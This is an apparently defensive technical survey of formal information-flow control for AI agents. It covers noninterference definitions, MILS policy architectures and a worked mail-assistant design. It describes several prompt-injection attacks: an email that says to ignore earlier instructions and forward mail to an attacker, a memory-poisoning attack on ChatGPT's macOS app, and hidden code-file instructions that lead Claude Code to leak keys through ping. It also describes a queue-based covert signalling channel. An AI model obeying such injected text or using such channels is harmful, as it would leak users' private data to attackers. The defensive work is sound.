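# Formal specification of permitted information flows and control relations in AI agent architectures

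## What an agent's architecture is and what it means to restrict it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Its architecture consists of components (or modules), such as language models, memory stores, tools and the code that joins them, and the connections between them. A component is a part of the agent that has its own state and interacts with the rest only through declared connections. Restricting an architecture means specifying which components may send information to which others, and which may control which others, then enforcing those rules while the system runs. Security engineers have done this for operating systems and military networks for decades. Agents are harder to restrict because some of their components learn their behaviour in training instead of following code a programmer wrote.

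### The agent loop and prompt injection

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) adopts the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function that ordinary code can run, for example to search a mailbox, read a file or send a message.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop. The developer writes a system message with standing instructions, and the user adds a task. The program joins these messages into one string of text and passes it to the model with a list of the available tools. The model then produces either a reply in plain language or a structured request to call a tool with certain arguments. If it produces a request, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and passes the whole conversation back to the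 model. The loop ends when the model produces a final reply. The model's context is all the text it receives before it produces an output.

The model in this loop only emits text. The surrounding program controls whether a requested call runs, so it is a natural place for a designer to put a check.

Prompt injection occurs when a model obeys text in the data it reads as if that text were an instruction. Agents are vulnerable to it because the developer's instructions, the user's task and a stranger's email all end up in the same string in the model's context. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains text telling the agent to ignore earlier instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. If the model follows it, the attacker has used the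 agent's access to steal the message.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers not to treat prompt injection like SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection with prepared statements, which keep commands separate from data, but a language model has no such separation. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that detecting attacks, or training the model to rank instructions above data, tries to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. It recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with real authority that outsiders can trick into using its authority on their behalf.

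If nobody can make an agent reliable, we can still limit what it can reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, argues for treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and for enforcing security outside it. The paper examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds a failure to control information flow in every one. The researchers chose the attacks, so this does not estimate how often such failures occur. In one attack, a malicious document or website caused ChatGPT's macOS app to save the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in the address of an invisible image. Blocking either the flow of web text into the memory or the flow of private text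 to an outside server would have stopped the attack.

### Informing and controlling

Information flows from component A to component B when what B can observe depends on what A holds or does. Sending a message creates a flow, as does anything else about A that has an effect B can notice. Under a strict ban on flows, which security researchers call noninterference, changing information that an observer is not allowed to learn changes nothing the observer sees.

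A control relation is one component's power to invoke, approve, refuse, stop, change or create another. Control always requires a flow in the same direction. If A can stop B, for example, then how far B gets and what it later receives depend on what A does, and that dependence is a flow from A to B by the definition above. The same reasoning applies to the other kinds of control. A specification that lets A control B but forbids flow from A to B therefore contradicts itself.

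This point has caused practical difficulty in military systems. *Separation and Integration in MILS* (Rushby, 2008) describes an unclassified computer that sends data to a secret one. Sending data in that direction is harmless, but if the secret computer falls behind, it needs a way to signal the sender to wait. This control signal runs from secret to unclassified, so dishonest software on the secret side could use its pauses as a code. The paper proposes a trusted filter on the control channel that compares the acknowledgements with the data actually sent.

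In conventional software, one component often sends information to another without controlling it. A thermometer, for example, determines the number on a display but nothing else the display does. Information flow and control are much harder to separate when the recipient is a language model, because text that is permitted to enter the model's context can control what the model does next, as happens in prompt injection.

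### Labels for secrecy and trust

Engineers use labels to record how secret or trustworthy data is, because permissions between components do not distinguish between kinds of data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this technique to Denning's 1976 work.

The smallest useful scheme gives secrecy two values, public (L, for low) and secret (H, for high), and trust two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Costa and colleagues order them as L ⊑ H and T ⊑ U, where ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than", and data may move only in the direction of more restriction. Secret data must not become public, and untrusted data must not pass for trusted. Pairing the two scales gives four labels:

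- (T, L), trusted and public, is the bottom. Data with this label may go anywhere.
- (T, H) is trusted and secret, like an entry in the user's own address book.
- (U, L) is untrusted and public, like an advertisement from a stranger.
- (U, H), untrusted and secret, is the top. Data with this label may go only where the most restrictive label is acceptable.

The two middle labels are incomparable because one is more secret and the other less trustworthy, so data may not move between them in either direction. Every pair of labels still has a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. An order is a lattice if every pair has a join and also a most restrictive label that is no more restrictive than either.

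Suppose a stranger's email, labelled (U, L), asks for the user's home address, which the address book holds under (T, H). An agent drafts a reply from both. The draft's label is

(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H).

It is secret because it contains the address, and untrusted because a stranger influenced its content. Costa and colleagues give two rules, either of which would stop it from being sent. The first allows an action with consequences only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows data to be sent on a channel only if everyone who reads the channel is entitled to read the data.

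Notation varies here, in a way that can confuse. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep state across many requests, puts trusted data at the top of its trust scale, so its rule for combining labels raises secrecy and lowers trust:

(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂),

with c for confidentiality, i for integrity and ⊓ for the greatest label below both. The effect is the same as in the scheme of Costa and colleagues, who turned the trust scale upside down to get by with a single operation.

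Labels can also be more detailed, listing the people who may read a text or who may have influenced it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a text that combines the two. For trust, the combined text's label lists everyone who could have edited either document. If the same two groups could edit the two documents, all four people may have influenced the combined text.

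### A mail assistant with seven components

A small agent that handles email can serve as an example. The User is a person who makes a request, and the Planner, a language model, turns it into a list of steps. The Reader, a second language model, reads incoming messages and answers questions about them. The Inbox is untrusted because anyone may have written the mail it holds. The Store holds private data such as contacts and files, and the Sender is the tool that sends mail. Every tool call must pass through the Monitor, a runtime monitor made of trusted code that allows or denies the call.

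The split between Planner and Reader follows Willison's dual-LLM pattern. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) summarises this pattern as a privileged model that has access to tools but never receives untrusted data, and a quarantined model that processes untrusted data but has no tools.

A flow policy is the set of ordered pairs of components between which direct information flow is permitted. The mail assistant's policy has nine.

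| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| User | Planner | the request |
| User | Monitor | permitted recipients, approvals |
| Planner | Monitor | the steps, with blanks where data will go |
| Inbox | Reader | the text of messages |
| Reader | Monitor | summaries and extracted facts |
| Store | Monitor | private records |
| Monitor | Reader | the question to answer |
| Monitor | Sender | an approved message and its recipient |
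| Monitor | User | results, requests for approval |

Seven components form 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs. The policy permits nine of them and forbids the other 33, including Inbox to Planner, Store to Reader, and every direct route to the Sender except the Monitor's.

In the attack described earlier, the malicious email goes from the Inbox to the Reader. Even if the email takes full control of the Reader, the Reader can only pass text to the Monitor, because it has no arrow to the Sender. The Monitor puts that text into the blank that the plan reserved for a summary. The mail still goes to the manager because the User supplied the recipient. Because no arrow restricts the content of the summary, it may well be nonsense or deliberately false.

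This protection makes the assistant less useful. The Planner receives no information about what the mail contained or whether the Monitor refused its plan, so it has to fix all the steps in advance. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and a fixed final response can solve it whatever the data are. The assistant can carry out "Summarise the top three emails and send the summary to my manager", because the steps can be fixed beforehand and the text filled in later, but it can't carry out "Do whatever today's emails ask me to do", because those steps depend on the contents of the emails.

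The policy has an arrow from the Store to the Monitor and none back, but an ordinary database waits for a query, and a query is a flow from the Monitor to the Store. Using such a database would therefore require a tenth arrow. Rushby's 2008 report avoids this problem with what he calls a port, a region of memory that the source writes and the destination can only read. If the Store publishes its records in a port, the Monitor can read them without any effect that the Store could observe. The same arrangement works for the Reader and the Inbox. This also means that no component can command the Store or the Inbox, so the assistant cannot add a contact or delete a message.

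The nine pairs cover only direct flows. Private data can still reach the Sender through the Monitor, since some messages should contain private data. A policy is intransitive if it lets A inform B and B inform C but lets A reach C only through B. Such a policy relies heavily on B to control what passes from A to C. Even the Planner can receive a stranger's text indirectly, because the text can pass from the Inbox through the Reader and the Monitor to the User, who may carelessly paste it into the next request.

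### Rushby's policy architecture

Diagrams of this kind go back to work that Rushby and Brian Randell did at Newcastle in the early 1980s. They observed that computer security mixes up the problem of enforcing rules about where sensitive information may go with the problem of stopping leaks between programs that share a machine. MILS (once short for "Multiple Independent Levels of Security", now just a name) is the modern descendant of their design and handles the two problems separately. DeLong, Hanz and Rushby (2009), in *An Application of the MILS Approach To Secure Information Sharing*, list the F-35 fighter among the systems that use it.

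A MILS design begins with what Rushby calls a policy architecture, a diagram in which boxes represent components, some trusted and some not, and one-way arrows represent the permitted information flows. In his smallest example, information flows from a sensitive repository to a trusted release agent, which removes whatever must stay secret, and then to a network. The diagram has no arrow directly from the repository to the network. Rushby (2011), in *From DSS to MILS?*, remarks that the absence of an arrow is "often the key decision".

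Rushby's 2008 report illustrates the benefit with a device that receives readable messages from one network and sends them, encrypted, to another. Address headers have to stay readable, so they bypass the encryption. If the device is built as a single program, its security depends on all of its code, including the operating system and network software, because any of it might leak readable text. Rushby divides the device into four boxes: a red side that receives, a black side that transmits, an encryption unit, and a bypass that lets through only what looks like a header. Because there is no arrow from red to black, security no longer depends on the bulky software on either side, even if it is buggy or malicious. The assurance effort goes into the small encryption unit and bypass, and the mechanism that keeps the boxes apart.

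The restriction then depends entirely on that mechanism. DeLong and colleagues require the underlying system to provide the channels shown as arrows in the drawing and guarantee that no others exist, whatever the untrusted components do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also describes an attack on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code through a channel its developers had missed. They required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for the network command ping. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and ping an address that contained them, and the address lookup carried the keys to the attacker.

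DeLong and colleagues also show that the placement of trusted components matters. Their example is a large, untrusted pilot-training program whose output went to several audiences with different clearances. They rejected an initial proposal to filter each output because nobody could tell which sensors had contributed to a given number, and therefore how secret it was. Their preferred design filters the inputs and runs a separate copy of the program for each audience, so that no copy holds data its audience may not see. A language model whose context mixes information of different secrecy levels presents the same problem, and the argument for filtering inputs applies to it directly.

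### Drexler's open agency, and the reply to it

*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) proposes dividing an agent into separate roles, somewhat like a human organisation. Much of the discussion among people who worry about advanced AI had assumed a single powerful agent with its own goals and private plans. In Drexler's arrangement, generative models propose plans in response to a prompt, other models criticise and compare them, people or further models choose, task-specific agents carry out small bounded steps, and independent monitors watch the results. Plans pass between the parts in a readable form, so a badly explained plan can be rejected. Drexler stresses that he is describing roles and relationships, and that any role could go to an arbitrarily capable model.

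The proposal is looser than a policy architecture because it names the roles but doesn't specify which roles may inform which others. Without such a rule, the planner could be influencing the critics that are supposed to judge it.

A commenter on Drexler's post raised a different objection, that a system may go wrong even if each of its parts is mostly aligned, because the way they are arranged creates pressures such as competition for a larger budget. Software engineers have long known a milder version of this problem, called feature interaction, in which parts that pass their own tests fail when combined, as *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) recounts.

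*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) states the objection formally. Suppose one agent has capability u₁, another has u₂, and a forbidden outcome f requires both, written ({u₁, u₂}, {f}). Neither agent can reach f alone, but they can reach it together. Reading private files and sending mail to strangers are such a pair. Spera concedes that the mathematics is old and the counterexample deliberately minimal. He also examined 900 recorded tool-use sequences from two public benchmarks and found steps with such joint requirements in 42.6% of them, which suggests that these requirements are common, though not necessarily dangerous.

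Spera adds that no graph with arrows between pairs can represent the failure. This doesn't rule out a flow policy made of pairs, because its arrows have a different meaning. In Spera's graphs, an arrow from u to v means that u alone is enough for v. In a flow policy, it means only that u can influence v, and a component that combines two inputs has two incoming arrows. If no chain of permitted arrows leads from the Inbox to some component, then no combination of capabilities will carry a stranger's text there, provided the system has no flows other than the permitted ones. The theorem is still a reason not to certify components one at a time and assume that the combination is safe. In the mail assistant, this matters most at the Monitor, where untrusted text, private data and the power to send come together.

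Rushby made a related distinction in 2011. He accepted the general belief that safety and security do not carry over from parts to whole, but held that information-flow properties can be built up from components. He offered this as a conviction and a research programme, without a finished proof. For agent safety in general, Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. A flow policy avoids this limit because it restricts only where the effects of the Reader's actions can go, which does not require predicting what the Reader will do.

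That is less clearly enough for an agent than it was for an encryption device. Rushby's trusted boxes were small programs that an engineer could read, and a box that grew too complicated could be split. The Planner and the Reader are trained networks, which have no comparable internal modules with declared connections along which to split them. The Monitor is ordinary code, but it has to act on text they wrote. If a design is written in an architecture description language (a formal notation for a system's components, their connections and the rules these must obey), a tool can confirm that it contains the nine arrows and none of the other 33. It is unclear how much that confirmation guarantees about the running agent when some of the boxes are trained.

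## Defining exactly what a forbidden flow is

The mail assistant's diagram has no arrow from the Store to the Sender. This could mean that private records never affect outgoing mail, or that they affect it only when the Monitor passes them on. The first reading forbids most of the mail the assistant is meant to send, while the second allows it. A tool that confirms the nine arrows therefore establishes nothing about the assistant's behaviour until someone defines what an arrow means. Computer scientists have proposed several definitions since 1982, and more than one turned out to be faulty.

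### The architecture and the machine

*Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2012) defines an architecture as a pair (D, ↣). D is a set of components, which the security literature calls domains, and ↣ is the flow policy, where u ↣ v means that information may flow from u to v. The relation is reflexive (u ↣ u for every u) because nothing can stop a component from informing itself. For the mail assistant, D has seven members and ↣ has sixteen pairs, the nine arrows plus a loop for each component.

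The arrows have to constrain something that runs. Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues, in *The MILS Component Integration Approach To Secure Information Sharing*, treat each box as a state machine . Van der Meyden describes the whole system as one such machine, with these parts:

- a set S of states, including an initial state s₀;
- a set A of actions, and a function dom, where dom(a) is the component that performs action a;
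- a function step, where step(s, a) is the one state that follows when a happens in state s;
- a function obs, where obs(u, s) is what component u sees in state s.

A history, written α or β, is a finite sequence of actions, and s₀·α is the state the machine reaches from s₀ by performing α.

The main definitions of security all share one form. Each supplies a function X, where X(α, u) is the most that u may know about the history α. A system is secure if, for every component u and all histories α and β,

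if X(α, u) = X(β, u), then obs(u, s₀·α) = obs(u, s₀·β).

When two histories differ only in ways that u may not learn about, u sees the same thing after both. The only dispute is over X.

### Purging the history

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. Their X deletes every action by a component that has no arrow to u:

purge(α, u) = the actions a in α for which dom(a) ↣ u, in their original order.

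A secure system therefore looks to u as if the deleted actions had never happened. Van der Meyden calls this P-security.

It works well for military classification levels, where anything that may flow from unclassified to secret and from secret to top secret may also flow directly from unclassified to top secret. Such a policy is transitive. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) proves that the transitive policies are exactly those that an ordered set of labels can express. The labels are found by grouping components that may inform each other into one class, giving each class a label, and ordering the labels by the permitted flows between classes.

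The mail assistant's policy is not transitive, and purging gives absurd results for it. Take the history s i m, in which the Store publishes a record (s), a message arrives in the Inbox (i), and the Monitor carries out the next step of the plan (m). Apart from the Sender itself, only the Monitor has an arrow to the Sender, so

purge(s i m, Sender) = m.

The Sender's view must then be the same whether or not the Store published anything. The user's request, the Planner's steps and the Reader's summary all disappear from the history in the same way. The Monitor could send only the mail it would have sent with no request, plan or data.

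Rushby finds the same problem in the encryption device described earlier. Under P-security, activity on the red side must not affect the black side, which transmits, even though all of the black side's data come from the red side. He finds only one interpretation under which A ↣ B and B ↣ C make sense without A ↣ C, in which B consists of two halves that never communicate, one receiving from A and the other sending to C. A designer might as well represent these halves as two separate components.

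Adding arrows until the policy is transitive would make it too permissive. The mail assistant would need 26 arrows instead of nine, and one would run from the Inbox to the Planner. The User, Planner, Reader and Monitor can all reach one another along the existing arrows, so they would share a single label, and the policy would no longer keep a stranger's text away from the Planner.

### The intransitive purge

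What the designer of a trusted intermediary wants is weaker than P-security. The Store's action may affect the Sender, but only if the Monitor acts in between. Haigh and Young turned this idea into a definition in 1987. Their method reads a history backwards from its end and maintains a set of components through which an earlier action could still reach u. Writing ε for the empty history and aα for a history that begins with a and continues with α, the set is

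sources(ε, u) = {u}

sources(aα, u) = sources(α, u) ∪ {dom(a)} if dom(a) ↣ v for some v in sources(α, u), and sources(α, u) otherwise.

The intransitive purge keeps an action only if its component belongs to the set at that point:

ipurge(ε, u) = ε

ipurge(aα, u) = a · ipurge(α, u) if dom(a) is in sources(aα, u), and ipurge(α, u) otherwise.

For s i m as seen by the Sender, the set starts as {Sender}. The last action is m, and the Monitor has an arrow to the Sender, so m stays and the Monitor joins the set. Before it comes i. The Inbox has an arrow only to the Reader, which is not in the set, so i goes. The Store has an arrow to the Monitor, so s stays. The result is

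ipurge(s i m, Sender) = s m.

The private record may now affect the mail, but the unread message may not. All four actions remain in s i r m, where the Reader acts between the message's arrival and the Monitor's action. The message disappears from s r i m because the Reader acts before it arrives, and from s i m r because the Reader acts after the Monitor. A record that the Store publishes after the Monitor's last action also disappears, so s m s reduces to s m.

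Van der Meyden calls security under this definition IP-security. Rushby showed that for transitive policies it is equivalent to the original definition. Goguen and Meseguer's first suggestion for handling intermediaries was incorrect, and Rushby argued that Haigh and Young's theorem for verifying their own definition was incorrect too. He therefore used a program to check his replacement theorem. The theorem was correct, but fifteen years later van der Meyden pointed out a fault in the definition of security it was about.

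### Knowledge that no intermediary had

The fault concerns order. In *What, Indeed, Is Intransitive Noninterference?*, van der Meyden (2015) argues that Haigh and Young's definition admits flows that contradict the intuition behind it. van der Meyden (2008), in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*, gives the counterexample in full. It has five components: two secret ones, H₁ and H₂, a release agent for each, D₁ and D₂, and a recipient L. The policy is

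H₁ ↣ D₁ ↣ L and H₂ ↣ D₂ ↣ L.

The histories h₁h₂d₁d₂ and h₂h₁d₁d₂, where each lower-case letter is an action by the matching component, differ only in which secret component acted first. Since both secret actions precede both releases, the intransitive purge for L deletes nothing from either history, so L is allowed to distinguish them.

A system in which every component sees exactly its own intransitively purged history is IP-secure by construction. In such a system, after the first history, L can see that h₁ came before h₂. But D₁ has seen only h₁ and D₂ only h₂, so they could not work out the order even by pooling everything they had seen. Since D₁ and D₂ are L's only sources, the information about the order must have reached L by a route that isn't in the diagram.

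Van der Meyden's repair replaces the flat list of surviving actions with a nested record of who could have told whom. He calls it TA-security, for the transmission of information about actions. Its X is

ta(ε, u) = ε

ta(αa, u) = (ta(α, u), ta(α, dom(a)), a) if dom(a) ↣ u, and ta(α, u) otherwise,

where αa is the history α followed by the action a. When a component with an arrow to u acts, u may learn that the action happened, along with everything the acting component could legitimately know at that moment. When any other component acts, u may learn nothing.

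For both histories in the counterexample, the formula gives L the same value:

((ε, (ε, ε, h₁), d₁), (ε, ε, h₂), d₂).

Here h₁ is part of what D₁ passed on and h₂ is part of what D₂ passed on, and nothing orders the two. L must see the same thing after both histories, so the constructed system correctly fails the test.

In the mail assistant, ta(s i m, Sender) = (ε, (ε, ε, s), m), which contains the same two actions as the intransitive purge. The two definitions give different results for the Monitor if it can read a log of the user's requests and the messages that the Reader has processed, in order of arrival. The log satisfies the intransitive purge, which keeps both kinds of event in their original order. But the log also shows the Monitor whether a message came before or after a request, which is information that neither the User nor the Reader has. TA-security therefore forbids the log,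 and a designer who wants to keep it has to draw it as a separate component with its own arrows.

TA-security may still be too weak for some purposes, and van der Meyden names one that fits a mail program rather well. A release agent can forward an email attachment without opening it. This satisfies TA-security, because the agent was entitled to know the contents even though it never looked. He offers a stricter definition, TO-security, in which an acting component can pass on only what it has actually observed:

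to(ε, u) = obs(u, s₀)

to(αa, u) = (to(α, u), view(α, dom(a)), a) if dom(a) ↣ u, and to(α, u) otherwise.

Here view(α, v) is the record of everything v has done and seen during α, without repeated observations. A Monitor that copies a private record into a message without examining it would fail this test.

TO-security, the stricter test, has two drawbacks. Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues show in *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference* that an algorithm can decide P-, IP- and TA-security for a finite-state system in polynomial time, but no algorithm can decide TO-security in general. Also, a secure system stays secure under the other three definitions when its components see less, but it can become insecure under TO-security if the release agent can no longer see the information it passes on.

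P-security implies TO-security, which implies TA-security, which implies IP-security. TA-security is the sensible choice for the mail assistant because it lets the Monitor release records, fixes the flaw in the intransitive purge, and can be checked by a tool. None of the four definitions determines whether the Monitor should have released a particular record. Declassification rules have to cover that.

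### Splitting a component

Designers rarely draw the final diagram first. They draw a few large boxes and later divide them, and they would like to know that a system built to the detailed diagram still obeys the original one. Van der Meyden proves that it does under two conditions. Let (D₁, ↣₁) be the detailed architecture and (D₂, ↣₂) the original, and let r be a function that assigns each detailed component to the box it came from. Then r is a refinement mapping if

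1. every box in D₂ has at least one component of D₁ assigned to it, and
2. whenever u ↣₁ v, also r(u) ↣₂ r(v).

The detailed architecture must implement every box. It may leave out arrows, but it can have an arrow between two parts only if the original has one between the boxes they belong to. A system that is secure for the detailed architecture is also secure for the original, provided we count each part's actions and observations as those of its box. The theorem holds for P-, TO-, TA- and IP-security.

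For example, if a direct flow from the Inbox to the Monitor is forbidden, the Inbox has no arrow to the Monitor, and condition 2 ensures that it has no arrow to any part of the Monitor either. An action by the Inbox then changes nothing visible to any part, so it changes nothing visible to the Monitor as a whole.

Suppose a designer splits the Monitor into a Gate and a Filler. The Gate checks recipients and approvals. The Filler puts text into the blanks and hands the finished message to the Sender.

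| Detailed arrow | Arrow in the original | In the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| User → Gate | User → Monitor | yes |
| Planner → Gate | Planner → Monitor | yes |
| Gate → Reader | Monitor → Reader | yes |
| Gate → User | Monitor → User | yes |
| Gate → Filler | Monitor → Monitor | yes (loop) |
| Reader → Filler | Reader → Monitor | yes |
| Store → Filler | Store → Monitor | yes |
| Filler → Sender | Monitor → Sender | yes |
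| Filler → User | Monitor → User | yes |

These, together with the two arrows that don't touch the Monitor, make a correct refinement. The design is also better because the Gate has no arrow from the Reader or the Filler, so a stranger's text can influence the choice of recipient only through the User. If the Monitor had not been split, the diagram would have allowed a shorter route.

Suppose the designer adds an arrow from the Gate to the Planner so that the Gate can report a refused plan and the Planner can try another. In the original diagram, this would be an arrow from the Monitor to the Planner. The policy forbids that arrow, so condition 2 fails and the theorem no longer applies.

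The refusal is arguably too strict here. The Gate holds nothing from the Inbox except what the User passed on, and the User can already write to the Planner. The original diagram couldn't show this because its Monitor was a single box that handled everything. The remedy is to replace that diagram with one that already separates the Gate and the Filler, and to have whoever approved the old policy approve the new one. The new approval is needed because refinement lets a designer add detail without further approval, but doesn't let them add permissions.

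An architecture can be refined in several steps, since a refinement of a refinement is still a refinement of the original. But the theorem covers a system as a whole, and van der Meyden left to later work the question of how to combine architectures that different people designed separately.

### Checking reads and writes

A polynomial-time algorithm for TA-security is little use if the number of states is enormous. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of only 1,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible contexts, which is far too many for any tool to enumerate.

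Rushby's method, called unwinding, replaces the comparison of whole histories with conditions on single steps. For each component u, the verifier chooses an equivalence relation between states, s ∼ᵤ t, meaning that s and t look alike to u. The relations must satisfy three conditions for all states s and t and every action a:

- if s ∼ᵤ t, then obs(u, s) = obs(u, t);
- if s and t look alike both to u and to dom(a), then step(s, a) and step(t, a) look alike to u;
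- if dom(a) has no arrow to u, then s ∼ᵤ step(s, a).

Rushby proved that these conditions imply IP-security. Van der Meyden later proved that they imply the stronger TA-security, and that every TA-secure system has relations that satisfy them once we rewrite it so that each state records its full history. Engineers who used Rushby's method were therefore already proving TA-security, the better definition, which is a fair argument that it is the one they had in mind.

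The most practical test uses a table of reads and writes. Divide the system's memory into named objects, and list for each component u the objects it may read, observe(u), and those it may change, alter(u). The table agrees with the policy if

whenever alter(u) and observe(v) have an object in common, u ↣ v.

If u can write something that v can read, then information can flow from u to v, so the policy must permit that flow. A program can check this condition from the table alone.

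The running system must also obey the table. A component's observations must depend only on the objects it may read. An action must change only objects that its component may write, and each object's new value must depend only on its old value and the objects the component may read. A system that meets these three requirements is TA-secure if the table agrees with the policy. The converse also holds, in the same sense as for unwinding, so a designer who uses such tables loses very little generality.

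For the mail assistant, one object per arrow is enough.

| Component | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| User | results | request, limits |
| Planner | request | plan |
| Inbox | | messages |
| Store | | records |
| Reader | messages, question | summary |
| Monitor | limits, plan, summary, records | question, outgoing, results |
| Sender | outgoing | |

Each component also has private working data that only it reads and writes. Every shared object has one writer and one reader, and each writer-reader pair is one of the nine arrows.

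A programmer could easily break this by replacing the objects limits, plan, summary and records with a single queue, into which the User, the Planner, the Reader and the Store all put their messages for the Monitor. Each of them checks whether the queue is full before writing, and that check is a read. The Reader can then write something that the Planner reads, so the table requires an arrow from the Reader to the Planner, which the policy lacks. A Reader under a stranger's control could signal to the Planner one bit at a time by filling the queue or leaving it empty. The release agent in van der Meyden's worked example has separate input buffers for its secret and public correspondents for this reason, so that each sender can check that its message has arrived without learning anything about the other's traffic.

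A trained component such as the Reader can meet the requirements because they concern only what it reads and writes, not what it computes. Ordinary code assembles the Reader's context, runs the network on it and stores the output. If that code draws only on the objects messages and question and the Reader's own working data, and writes only to summary and that working data, the Reader meets the requirements whatever its weights are. Van der Meyden suggests static analysis, in which a tool examines program code without running it, to confirm that each action stays within its row of the table. For a language model, the tool would need to analyse only the surrounding code, not the network. The result would cover only where the Reader's output can go, not whether the summary is true.

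### What the machine model assumes

These theorems are about an idealised machine, and an agent departs from it in several ways.

In the model, every component can attempt every action at any time. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (Eggert and van der Meyden, 2016) explains that this prevents an action's availability from conveying information. When a real attempt fails, the modeller represents it as an action that leaves the state unchanged. If the component can notice the failure, the modeller has to include the failure in the component's observations.

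Every history also starts from the same state s₀, and the definitions compare only actions. Records already in the Store at the start are therefore the same in every comparison, and a leak of them would go undetected. The modeller can avoid this by treating each record as the result of a Store action, as in the example above. Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* adds a companion notion called nonleakage, which deals with secrets in the state instead of secret actions.

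Assuming a fixed set of arrows is less realistic for agents, because users often connect new tools to them. Leslie's *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference* describes a web server with separate components for classified and unclassified traffic. To replace the classified component without interrupting service, an administrator temporarily lets it send its state to a configuration program, which copies the state to the replacement. The configuration program can still hold that state after the arrow is deleted. If it later upgrades the unclassified component, classified data can reach unclassified clients, although no single diagram ever showed the complete path. Eggert and van der Meyden extend TA-security to changing policies and find that the flows arrows permit are then not always the exact complement of the flows missing arrows prohibit. They give one definition based on permitted flows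 and another based on prohibited flows, and show that the two agree under a condition on the information components have about the current policy.

Van der Meyden acknowledges that his definitions leave out timing and probability. Both matter here, because a component can signal by being slow and language models usually produce text by random sampling. The network computes a probability for every candidate for the next token, and the software around it draws one. The same context can therefore produce different outputs on different runs, so no function step gives a single next state.

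Eggert and van der Meyden suggest that adding a component to represent the source of randomness can restore determinism in many cases. The policy must also include this component, which they consider a gain in clarity. For the mail assistant, this means adding one source of random numbers with an arrow to the Planner and another with an arrow to the Reader. Each model's output is then determined by its context and the random numbers it receives.

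The Planner and the Reader need separate random sources because software usually gets random numbers from a generator whose state changes with each draw. If they shared one generator, the number of draws the Reader made would change the numbers the Planner received next. The generator's state would be an object that the Reader writes and the Planner reads, which again requires the missing arrow from Reader to Planner.

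When the policy includes the random sources, TA-security must hold for every fixed sequence of random numbers, which is a demanding standard. Suppose a component encrypts a record by combining it with a fresh random key that nobody else has, and publishes the result. For any one key, the published text changes when the record changes, so the definition counts this as a flow. But an outsider would learn nothing about the record, because every possible text is equally likely whatever the record contains.

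A standard that compares only which outputs are possible is too lenient, because a Reader that reveals a secret 99 times in 100, and otherwise picks at random from all possible answers, has the same set of possible outputs whatever the secret is. Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang propose several ways to extend TA-security to systems with more than one possible next state in *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*. Probabilistic noninterference compares the probabilities of the outputs.

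Definitions based on possibility have another weakness, called the refinement paradox. A specification that lets the Reader choose any wording can look secure, because every wording is possible whatever the secret. But a program that always picks the wording that encodes the secret also satisfies that specification. Van der Meyden's theorem about splitting boxes avoids the paradox because his machines are deterministic and his refinements never remove possible behaviours. Replacing one language model with another is a different kind of change. If the only evidence of security was that the old model could have produced any output, that evidence does not carry over to the new one, but a table of reads and writes does, provided that the code around the new model touches the same objects.

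## Writing the architecture in a language a tool can check

The mail assistant's nine arrows and its table of reads and writes so far exist only on paper. Before a program can compare them, they have to be written in a fixed notation. Architecture description languages, which date from the 1990s, were made for this purpose, and they share most of their concepts but name them differently. *An Architectural Description Language for Secure Multi-Agent Systems* (Mouratidis, Kolp and colleagues, 2010) identifies a common core of components, interfaces, connectors and configurations. A configuration is the graph formed when connectors join components. The point where a component meets the outside is called a port in one language, a player in another and a constituent in a third.

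The languages differ more in which rules a tool can check.

| Kind of rule | What it restricts | Example for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | the graph of connections | no connection runs from the Inbox to the Planner |
| Protocol | the order of events on a connection | the Monitor can cope with a refusal from the User |
| Contract | the values a component accepts and produces | every outgoing message has a permitted recipient |
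| Information-flow type | what an output may depend on | no public output depends on a private record |

### Components and connectors in Acme

Acme, from Carnegie Mellon University, began as a format for exchanging designs between tools built for different languages. *An Overview Of Acme*, which draws on a 1997 paper by David Garlan, Robert Monroe and David Wile, lists seven basic elements. Components do the computing, and connectors carry the interactions between them. A component's interfaces are its ports, and a connector's are its roles. A system is a set of components and connectors with a list of which port attaches to which role. Properties hold any other information, and a representation describes the inside of an element as a smaller system.

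In this notation, the arrow from the Inbox to the Reader looks like this:

```
System mail_assistant = {
  Component Inbox   = { Port messages_out }
  Component Reader  = { Port messages_in }
  Connector mailbox = { Roles { writer, reader } }
  Attachments {
    Inbox.messages_out to mailbox.writer ;
    Reader.messages_in to mailbox.reader }
}
```

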